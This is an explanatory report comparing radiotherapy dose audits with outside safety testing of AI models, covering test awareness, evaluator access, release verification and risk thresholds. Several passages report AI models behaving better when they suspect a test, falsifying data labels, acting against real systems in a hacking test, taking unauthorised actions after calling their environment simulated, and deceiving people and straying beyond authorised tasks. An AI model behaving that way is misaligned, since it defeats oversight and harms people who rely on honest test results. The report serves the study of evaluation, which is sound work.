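A developer can also check whether such a simulation predicts what happens in real use. When OpenAI did this for GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT, its simulated rates of various kinds of misbehaviour were off by a median factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs 30 times in 100,000 conversations, an error of that size would mean a prediction of 20 or 45. Some of this error should cancel when OpenAI compares two models in the same simulation.

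This is the closest AI counterpart to the British study of hospitals' routine beam measurements, which showed how machines behaved between audits. But the British physicists could pool data from many hospitals because every hospital measured the same quantity. AI developers have different users who ask for different things, so their rates of misbehaviour in use are not directly comparable. Ordinary use also contains few of the extreme situations that safety evaluators worry about. For example, Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by its Mythos 5.1 model, but users seldom give a model a reason to underperform.

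Realistic tests can also be dangerous. UK AISI gave agents internet access in a hacking test because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real systems. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring runs live.

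A simulated internet is safer, but a model may notice the simulation. In UK AISI's test, GPT-6 Astra often considered whether it was in a simulation and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies. If Astra attacks outside targets only when it recognises that they are not real, the test exaggerates the danger. But in earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking unauthorised actions, so a model's claim that nothing is real is not very reassuring.

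### Equal settings when models differ in awareness

Identical settings do not give comparable results if one model recognises the test more often than another and behaves better when it does. In this invented example, two models each break a rule in 10% of runs when they suspect nothing and in 1% when they suspect a test:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model suspects a test | 20% | 70% |
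| Rule broken, all runs | 8.2% | 3.7% |
| Rule broken, after removing every run with suspicion | 10% | 10% |
| Rule broken, if reviewers can detect and remove only half of those runs | 9.0% | 5.2% |

The models would be equally risky in real use if they did not suspect a test there, but model B looks less than half as risky in the test. Removing the runs in which a model suspected a test solves the problem only if reviewers can find them all. Even then, the remaining runs may come mainly from the milder scenarios, which are less likely to make a model suspicious.

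Testing a reference model at every site would not help, because that model has its own rate of test awareness. Standardising the settings does not solve the problem either, and can increase awareness. When Apollo raised GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from very high to the maximum, the model's awareness rate rose from 41.1% to 50.6%. Evaluators who choose a setting to bring out a model's full ability may therefore make a propensity test less reliable.

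Evaluators could publish each model's awareness rate beside its score, using the same reviewer and definition for all models. They could also test each model on versions of the test that are easier or harder to recognise. If a model behaved much the same on versions it often suspected were tests as on versions it rarely suspected, awareness would be a less likely explanation for a good score. Awareness matters less in capability tests, provided the model does its best, and reviewers of those tests can concentrate on cheating and sandbagging.

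In a simulated research task run by Apollo, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100, about 200 times as often. OpenAI reports that Apollo did not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment, because the model so often knew it was being tested and Apollo had only three days to examine it. Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it could not check whether Sol suspected a test as often as Astra did.

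## Who controls the system under test

An outside evaluator can test an unreleased AI model only if its developer agrees. The developer decides when the test takes place, how long it lasts and what the evaluator may see. Apollo, for example, had only three days with GPT-6 Astra. Hospitals also control much of what happens in their own dosimetry audits.

### What hospitals and developers each control

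In a postal audit, hospital staff irradiate the pellets with no auditor present. If they misplace a pellet, the auditors may mistake the resulting error for poor calibration of the machine. A dishonest hospital could irradiate the pellets with its best machine and claim to have used another, and a laboratory that receives only the pellets would struggle to notice.

The hospital has no influence over how the auditors calibrate and read the pellets that measure the dose. Most hospitals also buy their accelerators, and many own the same type, so auditors know roughly what the machine should deliver. US researchers used standard data for common accelerators to flag 45 faulty dose calculations. Evaluators lack this kind of reference for a new AI model because no other company has the same one.

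| | Hospital in a postal audit | Developer in an outside test before release |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds the system | Usually a manufacturer | The developer |
| Who runs it during the test | Hospital staff | The developer, on its own servers |
| Who supplies the test items | The auditor | Usually the evaluator |
| Who reads or grades the results | The auditor's laboratory | Usually the evaluator |
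| Who chooses the settings | The auditor, through the protocol | The evaluator, within the developer's limits |

Outside AI evaluators often bring their own tasks and graders, much as radiotherapy auditors supply their own detectors, but they have less direct access to what they are testing. A detector pellet placed in the beam absorbs whatever the beam delivers. An evaluator who sends a prompt to a developer's server gets text back, and can't tell from the text alone which model wrote it or whether a filter changed it.

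Open-weight models are the exception, because evaluators can download them and run them on their own computers. This makes them good reference models, but the most capable models are usually closed.

### What evaluators get from each developer

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides the fullest recent comparison of developers' practice. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to early June 2026, some of it from the companies' own answers to a survey.

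| Developer and model | Outside testers before release | Deepest access reported | Longest test period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Pre-release versions, with full reasoning | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | UK AISI, its US counterpart CAISI, Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular | A version with no refusal training or filters, and reasoning where needed | Two to three weeks |
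| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Safety filters switched off | Two to three weeks |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo, Irregular, Scale AI and others | A version with no refusal training or filters | Not stated |
| Z.ai, GLM 5 | None | None | None |

For xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, the institute found no public information about such tests of their latest models.

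The difference between Google's access and OpenAI's matters in a capability test. Google removed the filters around the model, but the model itself may still have refused some tasks because of its training. Evaluators would then have to read the transcripts to tell whether a low score came from refusals or from lack of ability. Reasoning traces also help, since a model may write down why it is declining or giving up.

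The European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 working days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most outside tests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They describe a range of possible access periods, from none before release to more than 20 working days, but write that no company appears to have given more than 20.

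Evaluators with three weeks or less can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually lack time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. More time from developers would not always be enough. METR chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked the capacity.

OpenAI, Google and Meta all gave evaluators higher usage limits than ordinary customers, but still capped their usage. Running 40 hacking tasks five times each, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, would take up to 20 billion tokens. Under a cap of one billion tokens a day, that would take up to 20 days, compared with up to two days at 10 million tokens per attempt. A cap can therefore lead evaluators to choose a smaller token budget, which can lower the score.

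Running a private test on a developer's server also exposes the tasks to the developer. If the company stores them, they could later end up in its training data. Google says it neither logs nor keeps evaluators' inputs and outputs, though evaluators sometimes agree to share them. OpenAI offers to delete evaluators' data on request where technically possible. The EU code forbids signatories from storing or analysing test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission if doing so would undermine the test.

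A model tested before public release may already be in wide use inside the company. OpenAI said outside testers finished testing GPT-5.5 after its broad internal deployment, while Meta said outside testing of Muse Spark finished before that stage. The order matters because some risks, such as a model sabotaging the developer's own research, do not depend on public release.

### Three proposed levels of access

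The EU code asks for "appropriate" access but leaves open what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before:

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, black-box | Prompts and outputs, reasoning, versions without safety training, control over filters | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 working days |
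| 2, grey-box | Further training on the evaluator's data, control over sampling, log-probabilities, filter scores | Tool configurations, sampling settings, detailed test methods | At least 20 working days |
| 3, white-box | The model's internal activity, and further training towards a goal that the evaluator defines | Contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 working days |

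They suggest level 1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and level 2 for models much more capable than their predecessors. Level 3 might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation.

Level 1 carries the least security risk, but the result depends heavily on which prompts the evaluator thinks of. Sampling cannot cover every possible input, so the evaluator may miss a dangerous ability or a hidden trigger.

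Level 2 lets evaluators train the model further on their own examples, which can bring out abilities that its safety training had suppressed. It also gives them log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. If a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly 30% of the time, asking it 100 times would estimate this figure with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. When the answer is a single letter and the model does not reason first, the log-probabilities give the 30% directly. They help little with a long hacking task, where success depends on thousands of tokens and on what the tools return.

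Log-probabilities are risky to share because they can reveal details of the model's design, such as the size of its internal layers. Leaked details of the evaluator's training data or of weaknesses in the filters could also help attackers.

At level 3, evaluators can study the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. These may show that the model is deliberately underperforming when its answers and written reasoning do not. But this access could help someone reconstruct parts of the model, in extreme cases its weights. Charnock and colleagues think developers can limit the risk by keeping the model on their own servers or having evaluators work on site.

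The evidence for level 3 comes from open models, since no outside evaluator appears to have tried this access on a closed one. The case that level 2 is "clearly within reach" is stronger, because companies have already provided many of its parts. But they did so on separate occasions, some in 2022 and 2023, and nobody has yet shown that a developer can provide all the parts together before a release.

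Under this scheme, the tests of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not fully reach even level 1, because they were too short. OpenAI went beyond level 1 in other respects, for example by giving UK AISI the design of its monitoring system and the reasoning of its monitor models. A single overall level would hide these differences, so evaluators could report separate levels for model access, information and time next to every score. A low score on a dangerous task is less reassuring after three days of prompting than after a month that included further training.

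### OpenAI's request to use Codex

OpenAI has asked evaluators to run at least a baseline of its models in Codex, its own harness. Evaluators can use other harnesses as well, but the developer is still proposing part of the equipment used to test its own models.

The best argument for the request is that evaluators who use only a bare interface may report a lower capability than Codex users will have at release. A shared baseline would also help find site effects. Because the program is open-source, evaluators can read its code and keep a fixed copy.

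OpenAI is also unlikely to weaken Codex to make its models look harmless, because Codex is a product and a weaker version would put customers off.

OpenAI can change the model and the harness together, which makes it hard to tell which one raised a score. A fault in Codex would affect every evaluator who relied on it, and their agreement would then give false confidence, as it would if every hospital had been lent the same faulty barometer. Running the baseline also uses up part of a short test period and a capped token budget.

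On balance, the request is reasonable, provided Codex remains a minimum. Evaluators should name the exact version they used and run at least one harness that OpenAI did not write. If there is time for only one harness, the evaluators, not OpenAI, should choose it based on the claim they want to test.

### Checking that the tested model is the released one

A test result is useful to the public only if it applies to the model that people will use. The Future of Life Institute asked developers whether they had released the same version that went through their final round of safety tests. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai said yes. Google said that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" and had not mentioned them in the short report on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The published entry for OpenAI repeats Google's answer, including the Gemini version numbers, so readers cannot learn from it whether OpenAI released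 the version it tested.

These answers concern the companies' own tests. Outside evaluators often test an earlier version of the model, called a checkpoint, because the developer is still training it. UK AISI tested pre-release checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI gave evaluators early checkpoints of GPT-5.5 and later the final candidates for release. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change a lot during a 20-day test, so giving evaluators more time can make the version they test less representative of the final one. Evaluators could run most of their tests on an early checkpoint and then repeat a small fixed set of tasks on the final version.

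Repeating tasks would catch large changes but miss small ones. If the model solves 60% of 500 tasks both times, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 3.1 points, or about 2.2 points if the results on each task have a correlation of 0.5. A real fall of 2 points could not be distinguished from chance. Changes in rare behaviour would be even harder to detect, and the test would almost certainly miss a late change that doubled the rate of some misconduct from 1 in 500 runs to 2 in 500.

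Comparing log-probabilities is a much more sensitive check. The evaluator gives the same long text to the model before and after release and compares the probabilities assigned to each token, so a text of 10,000 tokens provides 10,000 comparisons. If the weights and the serving software are the same, the probabilities should be almost identical, while further training would shift many of them. The evaluator needs access to log-probabilities both before and after release.

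A developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of the model, a short code computed from its weights file. Changing a single number in the file would change the hash. An evaluator or government institute with access to both files could confirm that they match, but not that the company's servers were running that file. Protected hardware could in principle prove this, but Charnock and colleagues write that secure computing tools of this kind need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale.

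The way a company serves a model can alter its results, even when the trained weights are the same. The company may round the weights to fewer digits to save memory, which changes the model's output probabilities slightly. Small losses in accuracy add up over a long task. If a model needs 100 correct steps in a row and gets each one right 99.5% of the time, it completes the task in about 61% of attempts. If rounding reduces the rate to 99% per step, it succeeds in only about 37%. A test with short questions would hardly show the difference.

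A company can also change the system prompt, the default reasoning effort or the amount of text the model can take in without changing the weights. A product name may cover more than one model. OpenAI (2025) described GPT-5 as "a unified system of models", so evaluators need to record which model produced each response.

Some differences between the tested and released systems are intentional. A capability test should use a version without safeguards, which the public will never get. For a safeguard test, evaluators need the exact filters that the company will use. UK AISI received prototypes of the safeguards for GPT-5.5, so its findings would apply to the released product only if OpenAI did not weaken the safeguards afterwards.

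After release, anyone can buy access to the model and repeat a test without asking permission. This is the closest AI counterpart to a repeat audit of the same beam, and evaluators could do it every few months to catch later changes in how the model is served. The safeguards would be on, so evaluators could check the public product more easily than the model's full capabilities.

### Permission to publish

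Developers also influence what the public learns from outside tests. OpenAI lets evaluators publish freely about tests on a released model, but they need its approval to publish the results of tests done before release. Anthropic lets evaluators publish after a review, in which it may remove material. Google publishes its own summary and has the final say over the wording.

Company review does not necessarily distort an evaluator's findings. METR published a report on an OpenAI model and said the review had not changed its conclusions or tone. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, has also released its own report on GPT-5.5. But readers have to trust the evaluator about the effect of the review, because they can't see what the company removed.

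The terms are now in dispute. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar statement days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that in private talks both companies had sought significant control over publication. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies feared that evaluators working inside them could take trade secrets to rivals.

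That fear is reasonable, but one proposed remedy would hurt comparisons between developers. The companies discussed barring evaluators who work inside one company from working inside another at the same time. In the first British dosimetry comparison, auditors measured in one another's areas to check that they all worked the same way. If every developer had a separate team of evaluators, nobody could tell whether a difference in findings came from the models or from the teams. Evaluators could reduce the problem by having every team test the same reference model.

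Another solution is to give different readers different amounts of detail. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), distinguishes between the developer, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the public. A government institute could read the full report and state whether the public version leaves out anything that would change the report's conclusions. The public would then not have to rely on the developer's judgement of which withheld details matter.

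### What developers disclose about their own tests

Most published safety results still come from the developers themselves. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed STREAM, "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", with advice from 23 experts. It lists what readers need to know to interpret developers' results. The first version, described in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, covers question-and-answer tests of knowledge that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

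The checklist calls for the exact model version, the active safeguards, the number of questions, the grading method, the uncertainty, a human score for comparison and a description of what result would prove the company's conclusion wrong. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the company can show it to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports, all published before the standard, because they were among the most detailed. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met by at least one, but no single report came close to 16. The best-documented test in Anthropic's report at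 least partly met 11 of 23 criteria, compared with 11 of 20 for OpenAI's and 5 of 19 for Google's.

No report met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, a full account of the elicitation or a clear condition under which the company would have changed its mind. All three researchers had helped to write the standard, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finishing them.

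OpenAI tested o3 on questions about problems in virology experiments and asked it to choose one answer from a list. It scored 59%, the same as the older o1, which suggested that the new model was no better. The test's creators later asked both models to find every correct answer, which is much harder, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but not that an easier format might hide an improvement.

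Reports have become more informative since then, though unevenly. The Future of Life Institute found that the latest reports from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta described elicitation in some detail, including the tools and the number of attempts. xAI's gave little detail, and those from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral gave none.

The extra detail also reveals previously hidden differences. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks also used in the third joint test, Anthropic ran ten trials per task and reported the success rate for a single attempt, while Meta reported results for one to 30 attempts. Readers can therefore compare only the single-attempt figures, and even those may have been produced with different tools and token budgets.

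*Evaluation Cards* (2026) finds similar problems on a much larger scale. It presents a tool that collects 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checks how well each result is documented. It reports systematic gaps in the documentation and says that readers can't reliably compare results from different sources. Most of these results are not about safety, so they do not show whether the gaps that Reed and colleagues found have closed.

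McCaslin and colleagues say that their reporting standard does not assess the quality of the tests themselves, and they cite Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests as a warning. Dosimetry auditors guard against this by measuring the stated dose independently. The nearest counterpart in AI would be an outside expert who checks the developer's own test and can repeat it. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of such a review for the latest model of any of the nine developers it examined. However, Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028.

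### When developers test each other

Another developer has the skills and computers to run such a check. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies switched off some safeguards around their models for the exercise.

OpenAI's tests did not consistently favour its own models. Both Claude models matched OpenAI's o3 with a perfect score on one test of keeping a password secret, and did slightly better than o3 when a user's request conflicted with standing instructions. They did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to bypass their safety training, although in one scenario the gap disappeared once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. On questions designed to make models state false facts, the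 Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time.

OpenAI warned against treating these as exact comparisons, because it knew its own models better and had different access to them. For example, it tested Claude with prompts that testers had written to exploit weaknesses in particular OpenAI models. This gave Claude an advantage, since it may have had other weaknesses that nobody had looked for.

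The exercise also could not measure site effects, because each company used its own tests. When OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests gave different results for a model, the reason could have been the tasks, the grader or the harness. If both companies had also run one shared set of tasks on all the models, they could have estimated how much results depended on which company ran the tests, and whether each model scored better when its own developer tested it. OpenAI concluded that more standardisation would make future exchanges easier.

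OpenAI and Anthropic came close to another testing agreement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, adds that they dropped the plan after it reached the contract stage. An exchange between competitors lasts only as long as both want it, whereas hospitals can rely on an auditor whose programme continues from year to year.

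## Tolerances, consequences and the incentive to take part

In France, a hospital has to stop using a radiotherapy beam if an outside audit finds that its dose is off by more than 10%. AI developers face no comparable rule, and nobody has agreed on a test result that would trigger one. Radiotherapy auditors base their limits on what patients need, what detectors can measure and what hospitals can achieve. AI evaluators could collect data on measurement error and variation between sites, but they have little evidence of how a test score relates to harm.

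### How auditors set a dose tolerance

The chance of controlling a tumour rises with dose along an S-shaped curve, and so does the chance of damaging healthy tissue. According to the IAEA's *National Networks for Radiotherapy Dosimetry Audits*, a 5% change in dose typically changes the response by 10–30%. *Study of the uncertainty in the determination of the absorbed dose* explains that physicists base their accuracy requirements on the steepest curves.

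The tolerance also has to allow for noise in the auditors' detectors. Kry and colleagues give both figures for several postal programmes:

| Programme | Standard uncertainty | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, photon beams | 1.3% | 3.9% |
| Australia, electron beams | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| IROC, United States | 1.7% | 5% |
| IAEA, X-ray beams | 1.7% | 5% |
| Japan | 1.1% | 5% |

The Australian tolerances are exactly three times the standard uncertainty. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a perfect beam would fail about once in 370 audits. *Long term OSLD reader stability in the ACDS level one audit* confirms that the Australian service derived its tolerance from an uncertainty calculation.

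A tolerance this wide misses many real errors. Using IROC's figures, a beam that is 8% out would fail about 96% of the time, but one 3% out would fail only about one time in eight.

Even the rounding rule affects how many results fail. Some programmes round the ratio of measured to stated dose to two decimal places before judging it, so 1.054 passes, while others fail anything above 1.050. Kry and colleagues used the looser rule and expected noise alone to produce about 50 failures among their 210,167 results. Under the stricter rule, the same noise would produce about 180.

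If auditors based the tolerance only on measurement uncertainty, a worse detector would make the audit easier to pass. *Comparison of TLD calibration methods for 192Ir dosimetry* compares four ways to calibrate the same kind of detector for treatments that place a radioactive source inside the body. It sets the limit at two standard deviations, which would give a tolerance of 4% with the most precise method and 10% with the least precise. Auditors therefore need to cap the tolerance according to what patients can tolerate.

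They also look at what hospitals can achieve. *Is It Feasible to Tighten the Criteria for IROC's Anthropomorphic Phantoms?* (2014) applied stricter limits to the 30 most recent irradiations of two phantoms. With a limit of 5% instead of 7%, 83% of the head and neck irradiations would have passed, but only 67% of the prostate irradiations. The study concluded that there might be room to tighten the head and neck criteria.

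Two competent auditors can reach different verdicts on the same beam. *A comparison of IROC and ACDS on‐site audits* describes how the US and Australian services visited a Melbourne hospital on the same day. For one beam, the US auditors measured a dose 0.9% above the hospital's figure and the Australians 1.6% above it, mainly because only the Australians corrected for the beam's uneven profile. The beam passed the US audit, which had a tolerance of 3% for such visits. It also passed the Australian audit, which had a tolerance of 2.1%, but with a recommendation to improve because it exceeded the service's "optimal" level of 1.4%. The optimal level lets auditors recommend improvements without failing a hospital.

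### What follows a failed audit

France has some of the clearest rules. ANSM's *Annexe de la décision du 02/03/2004 fixant les modalités du contrôle* (2007), a legal text from the French medicines and medical devices agency, requires a postal dose check of every machine at least once every three years:

| Deviation | What the hospital must do | When the auditor tells the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Nothing | – |
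| 5–10% | Find the cause, correct it and repeat the test within two months | If the second result is still more than 5% out |
| Over 10% | Stop using the beam for the affected settings | Immediately |

In the most serious cases, the auditor sends new detectors along with the result and reads them within three working days of their return. The hospital can use the beam again only if the second result is within 5%.

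At first, a hospital that fails learns only whether its deviation was between 5% and 10% or above 10%. It receives the exact figures only after the second test, so the staff have to look for the cause instead of simply adjusting the output by the reported amount. The same rule would have suited the AI institutes' first joint test, where each institute knew the others' scores while looking for faults in its own software.

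ANSM's *Décision du 28/02/2023 fixant les modalités du contrôle de qualité des installations* (2023) keeps this dose check alongside a yearly audit of the hospital's own quality control. An accredited inspector checks that the staff did their tests on time, met the criteria and used detectors with a valid calibration. If the hospital has not corrected a fault three months later, the agency must be told within 12 working days.

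Graded consequences make sense because failures are common. Kry and colleagues found that only 0.63% of beams were outside the tolerance, but a hospital has many beams. In IROC's programme, 4.5% of institutions had at least one failure in a given year, and 19% had at least one over about eight years, so an automatic shutdown after any failure would have affected almost a fifth of institutions.

### Why hospitals take part

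In the United States, the main pressure to take part comes from clinical trials. Hospitals that want to offer IMRT in certain National Cancer Institute trials first have to pass a phantom test. A hospital that fails can't enrol patients in those trials until it passes, but it can go on treating other patients.

The condition has a gap, however. *FAQ's for Benchmarks* (2016), from IROC's Rhode Island office, says that a hospital need not repeat the test when it installs a new planning system or, in most cases, a new machine. Yet faulty beam models in planning systems caused many of the phantom failures. IROC's yearly postal check would catch a badly calibrated new machine but might miss a faulty beam model.

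Misson and colleagues report that British trials require an independent audit at least every three years, and sooner after a major change. Outside trials, NHS England asks centres in its service specification to use comparative audit to reduce variation. All 61 NHS centres belong to the regional audit network, and private centres in some regions have joined voluntarily. Almost every centre has had a first audit of the newer techniques, but nobody has funded the follow-up audits.

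Some countries legally require audits. Casares-Magaz, Marcu and colleagues (2021) report in *EFOMP survey results on national radiotherapy dosimetry audits* that national rules required audits in 58% of the 19 European countries that answered a survey sent to 33. Countries without audits may have been less likely to reply. In Belgium, the nuclear regulator requested a national programme, and every clinic took part between 2009 and 2011, according to *BELgian dosimetry Audits in RadioTherapy*. Australia's service was free and voluntary at first, as Williams and colleagues describe, but Kry and colleagues list it as mandatory by 2018.

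Many hospitals join audits voluntarily. One voluntary North American programme checked about 11,800 beams a year. But their willingness depends on how much work the audit involves. *Recommendations for safer radiotherapy* notes that accreditation, which involves a review of a clinic's documents, had gained little support in North America, and suggests regulation or a link to payment as stronger incentives. Posting a few detectors takes far less work, and the physicists want to know the result.

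### Agreement between evaluators and acceptable risk

A tolerance in AI safety evaluations could be a limit on how far evaluators may disagree about the same model, or a score above which a model is too dangerous to release without more protection.

Evaluators can use data to set a limit on how far results may differ, as the Australian auditors did. In the first joint test, the three institutes' scores for Llama on school mathematics had a standard deviation of 0.9 points after debugging. Three standard deviations would give a limit of 2.7 points. Singapore's first result was more than 6 points below the US one and would have failed, while the UK's was 1.6 points below and would have passed. Further rounds with more sites would make the limit more reliable.

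This tolerance would also need a ceiling, based on the decision that the scores inform. Without one, a rule of three standard deviations would accept almost any score if sites ran so few tasks that their scores varied by 10 points.

Even if evaluators agree on a model's score, someone has to decide which score is too dangerous. Developers have said little about this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' safety policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many policies used words such as "severe" with no way to measure them, and several judged a model's risk relative to competitors' models. If each company accepts slightly more risk than the last, a relative standard could weaken without anyone openly lowering it.

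The thresholds also differ in kind. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares three companies' policies on cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model would add expected harm "at severe scale". A model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyber threshold.

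### From a score to expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose to translate such thresholds into a common unit, the harm expected in a year. For each type of attack, the calculation is:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The harm that AI adds is the difference between the expected harm with AI and without it. In an invented example, criminals without AI make 1,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $2 million, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 8%, the total becomes $240 million, so AI adds $140 million. The figure also depends on how the developer releases the model. Limiting access to vetted users would lower it, while publishing the weights could raise it, because users could remove the safeguards.

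An attack often needs several steps to succeed, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. With four steps at 50% each, about 6% of attempts succeed. At 70% each, 24% do. A rise from 50% to 70% on a test of individual steps could therefore almost quadruple the number of successful attacks, much as a modest dose error on the steep part of the dose-response curve can have a large effect.

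The weak point is the data. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (90% range: $100 billion to $1 trillion). They assumed the figures for attack volumes, success rates and the effect of release conditions for illustration. Success in a simulated network is also only a rough guide to success against a real company. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too limited to propose a number.

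California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This definition sets a level of harm, but not the test score that would indicate it. Doctors could learn the effects of dose from their patients, but comparable evidence about biological attacks would require real attacks, so any threshold will have to be based on models, experiments with harmless substitutes and expert judgement.

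### A proposed standard for biological safeguards

Developers largely agree on how to describe the biological risk, but they have no shared way to assess it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that their thresholds are slight variations on the question of whether a model would significantly help people with limited expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models quickly reached top scores on the public tests, including those designed to capture practical laboratory skills, and that it was unclear what this implied for real attacks.

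In June 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, proposed a way to compare safeguards against biological misuse of AI models. Under the proposal, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, developers would report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk. They would also report how often the safeguards block harmless requests, how easily someone can bypass them, and how the model performs after a bypass.

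An invented example shows why one refusal rate is not enough:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 99% | 95% |
| Harmless requests refused | 20% | 2% |
| Harmful requests refused during a skilled attack | 60% | 90% |

Developer A looks better on the first line, but partly because it refuses a fifth of legitimate questions, and its safeguards hold up worse under attack. A shared test such as *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of refusals in biology, could supply the figures for the first two lines. The third depends on the attackers' skill and effort, so evaluators should first have at least two teams attack the same safeguards with the same budget and see how far their results differ.

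GovAI's report also recommends separate results for each way a developer offers the model, because a consumer app and a service for businesses may have different safeguards. French auditors likewise check each machine, not each hospital. Under the report's proposals, requirements would become stricter as a model's biological abilities grew, and developers would explain how they reassess the safeguards when someone finds a new weakness. Vetted scientists could get fuller access with extra oversight.

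The reporting parts of this proposal could start soon, since they require agreement only on tests and definitions. The proposed "safeguard levels" would be harder to introduce. They would combine the results to indicate whether a deployment is adequately protected against a given kind of attacker. The report only sketches these levels, and notes that current tests mostly ignore access controls and monitoring after release. Each level would be a threshold of acceptable risk, so it would need the link to harm that Anterola and colleagues could not establish for biology. Until that link is established, regulators could use the levels to rank safeguards but should not treat any level as proof of safety.

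International agreement would help, because a developer abroad could otherwise ignore the standard. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, and the Beijing-based Concordia AI have launched a working group on biological evaluations with experts from China, the European Union, the UK and the US.

### Why developers have weaker reasons to join

A hospital with a bad audit result has some work to do and may be embarrassed, but the correction benefits its own patients. A developer with a bad evaluation result may have to delay a product while its competitors sell theirs, and much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. In its policy, which Anterola and colleagues quote, Google DeepMind says that its measures would work for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

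Anonymity is also harder to provide for AI developers. A British hospital could compare itself with 60 others without revealing which result was its own. If five leading developers took part in a similar scheme, each would know its own score and could probably work out some of the others' scores from the published results. A developer that expected to come last would have a good reason not to take part.

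AI models also change faster than treatment machines. Output from British machines drifted upwards by an average of 0.9% a year, so an uncorrected machine would typically move by about 2.7% between audits three years apart and still be within a 5% tolerance. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a yearly audit could describe a model that the developer had already replaced. Another French rule requires a new machine to have its dose check before it treats a patient, and gives hospitals one month to arrange new checks after other changes that may affect the dose. An AI programme could similarly require a short test for each new model or major change to its safeguards.

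Developers sometimes accept the commercial cost of a bad result. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

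This is good evidence that a developer's own tests can stop a release. But OpenAI chose the tests, set the pass mark and decided what to do about the result. Another company might have released a model that behaved the same way, and no outsider could have compared the two. OpenAI could also move on to another model within weeks, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A smaller company with one product and little money might find it much harder to stop a release.

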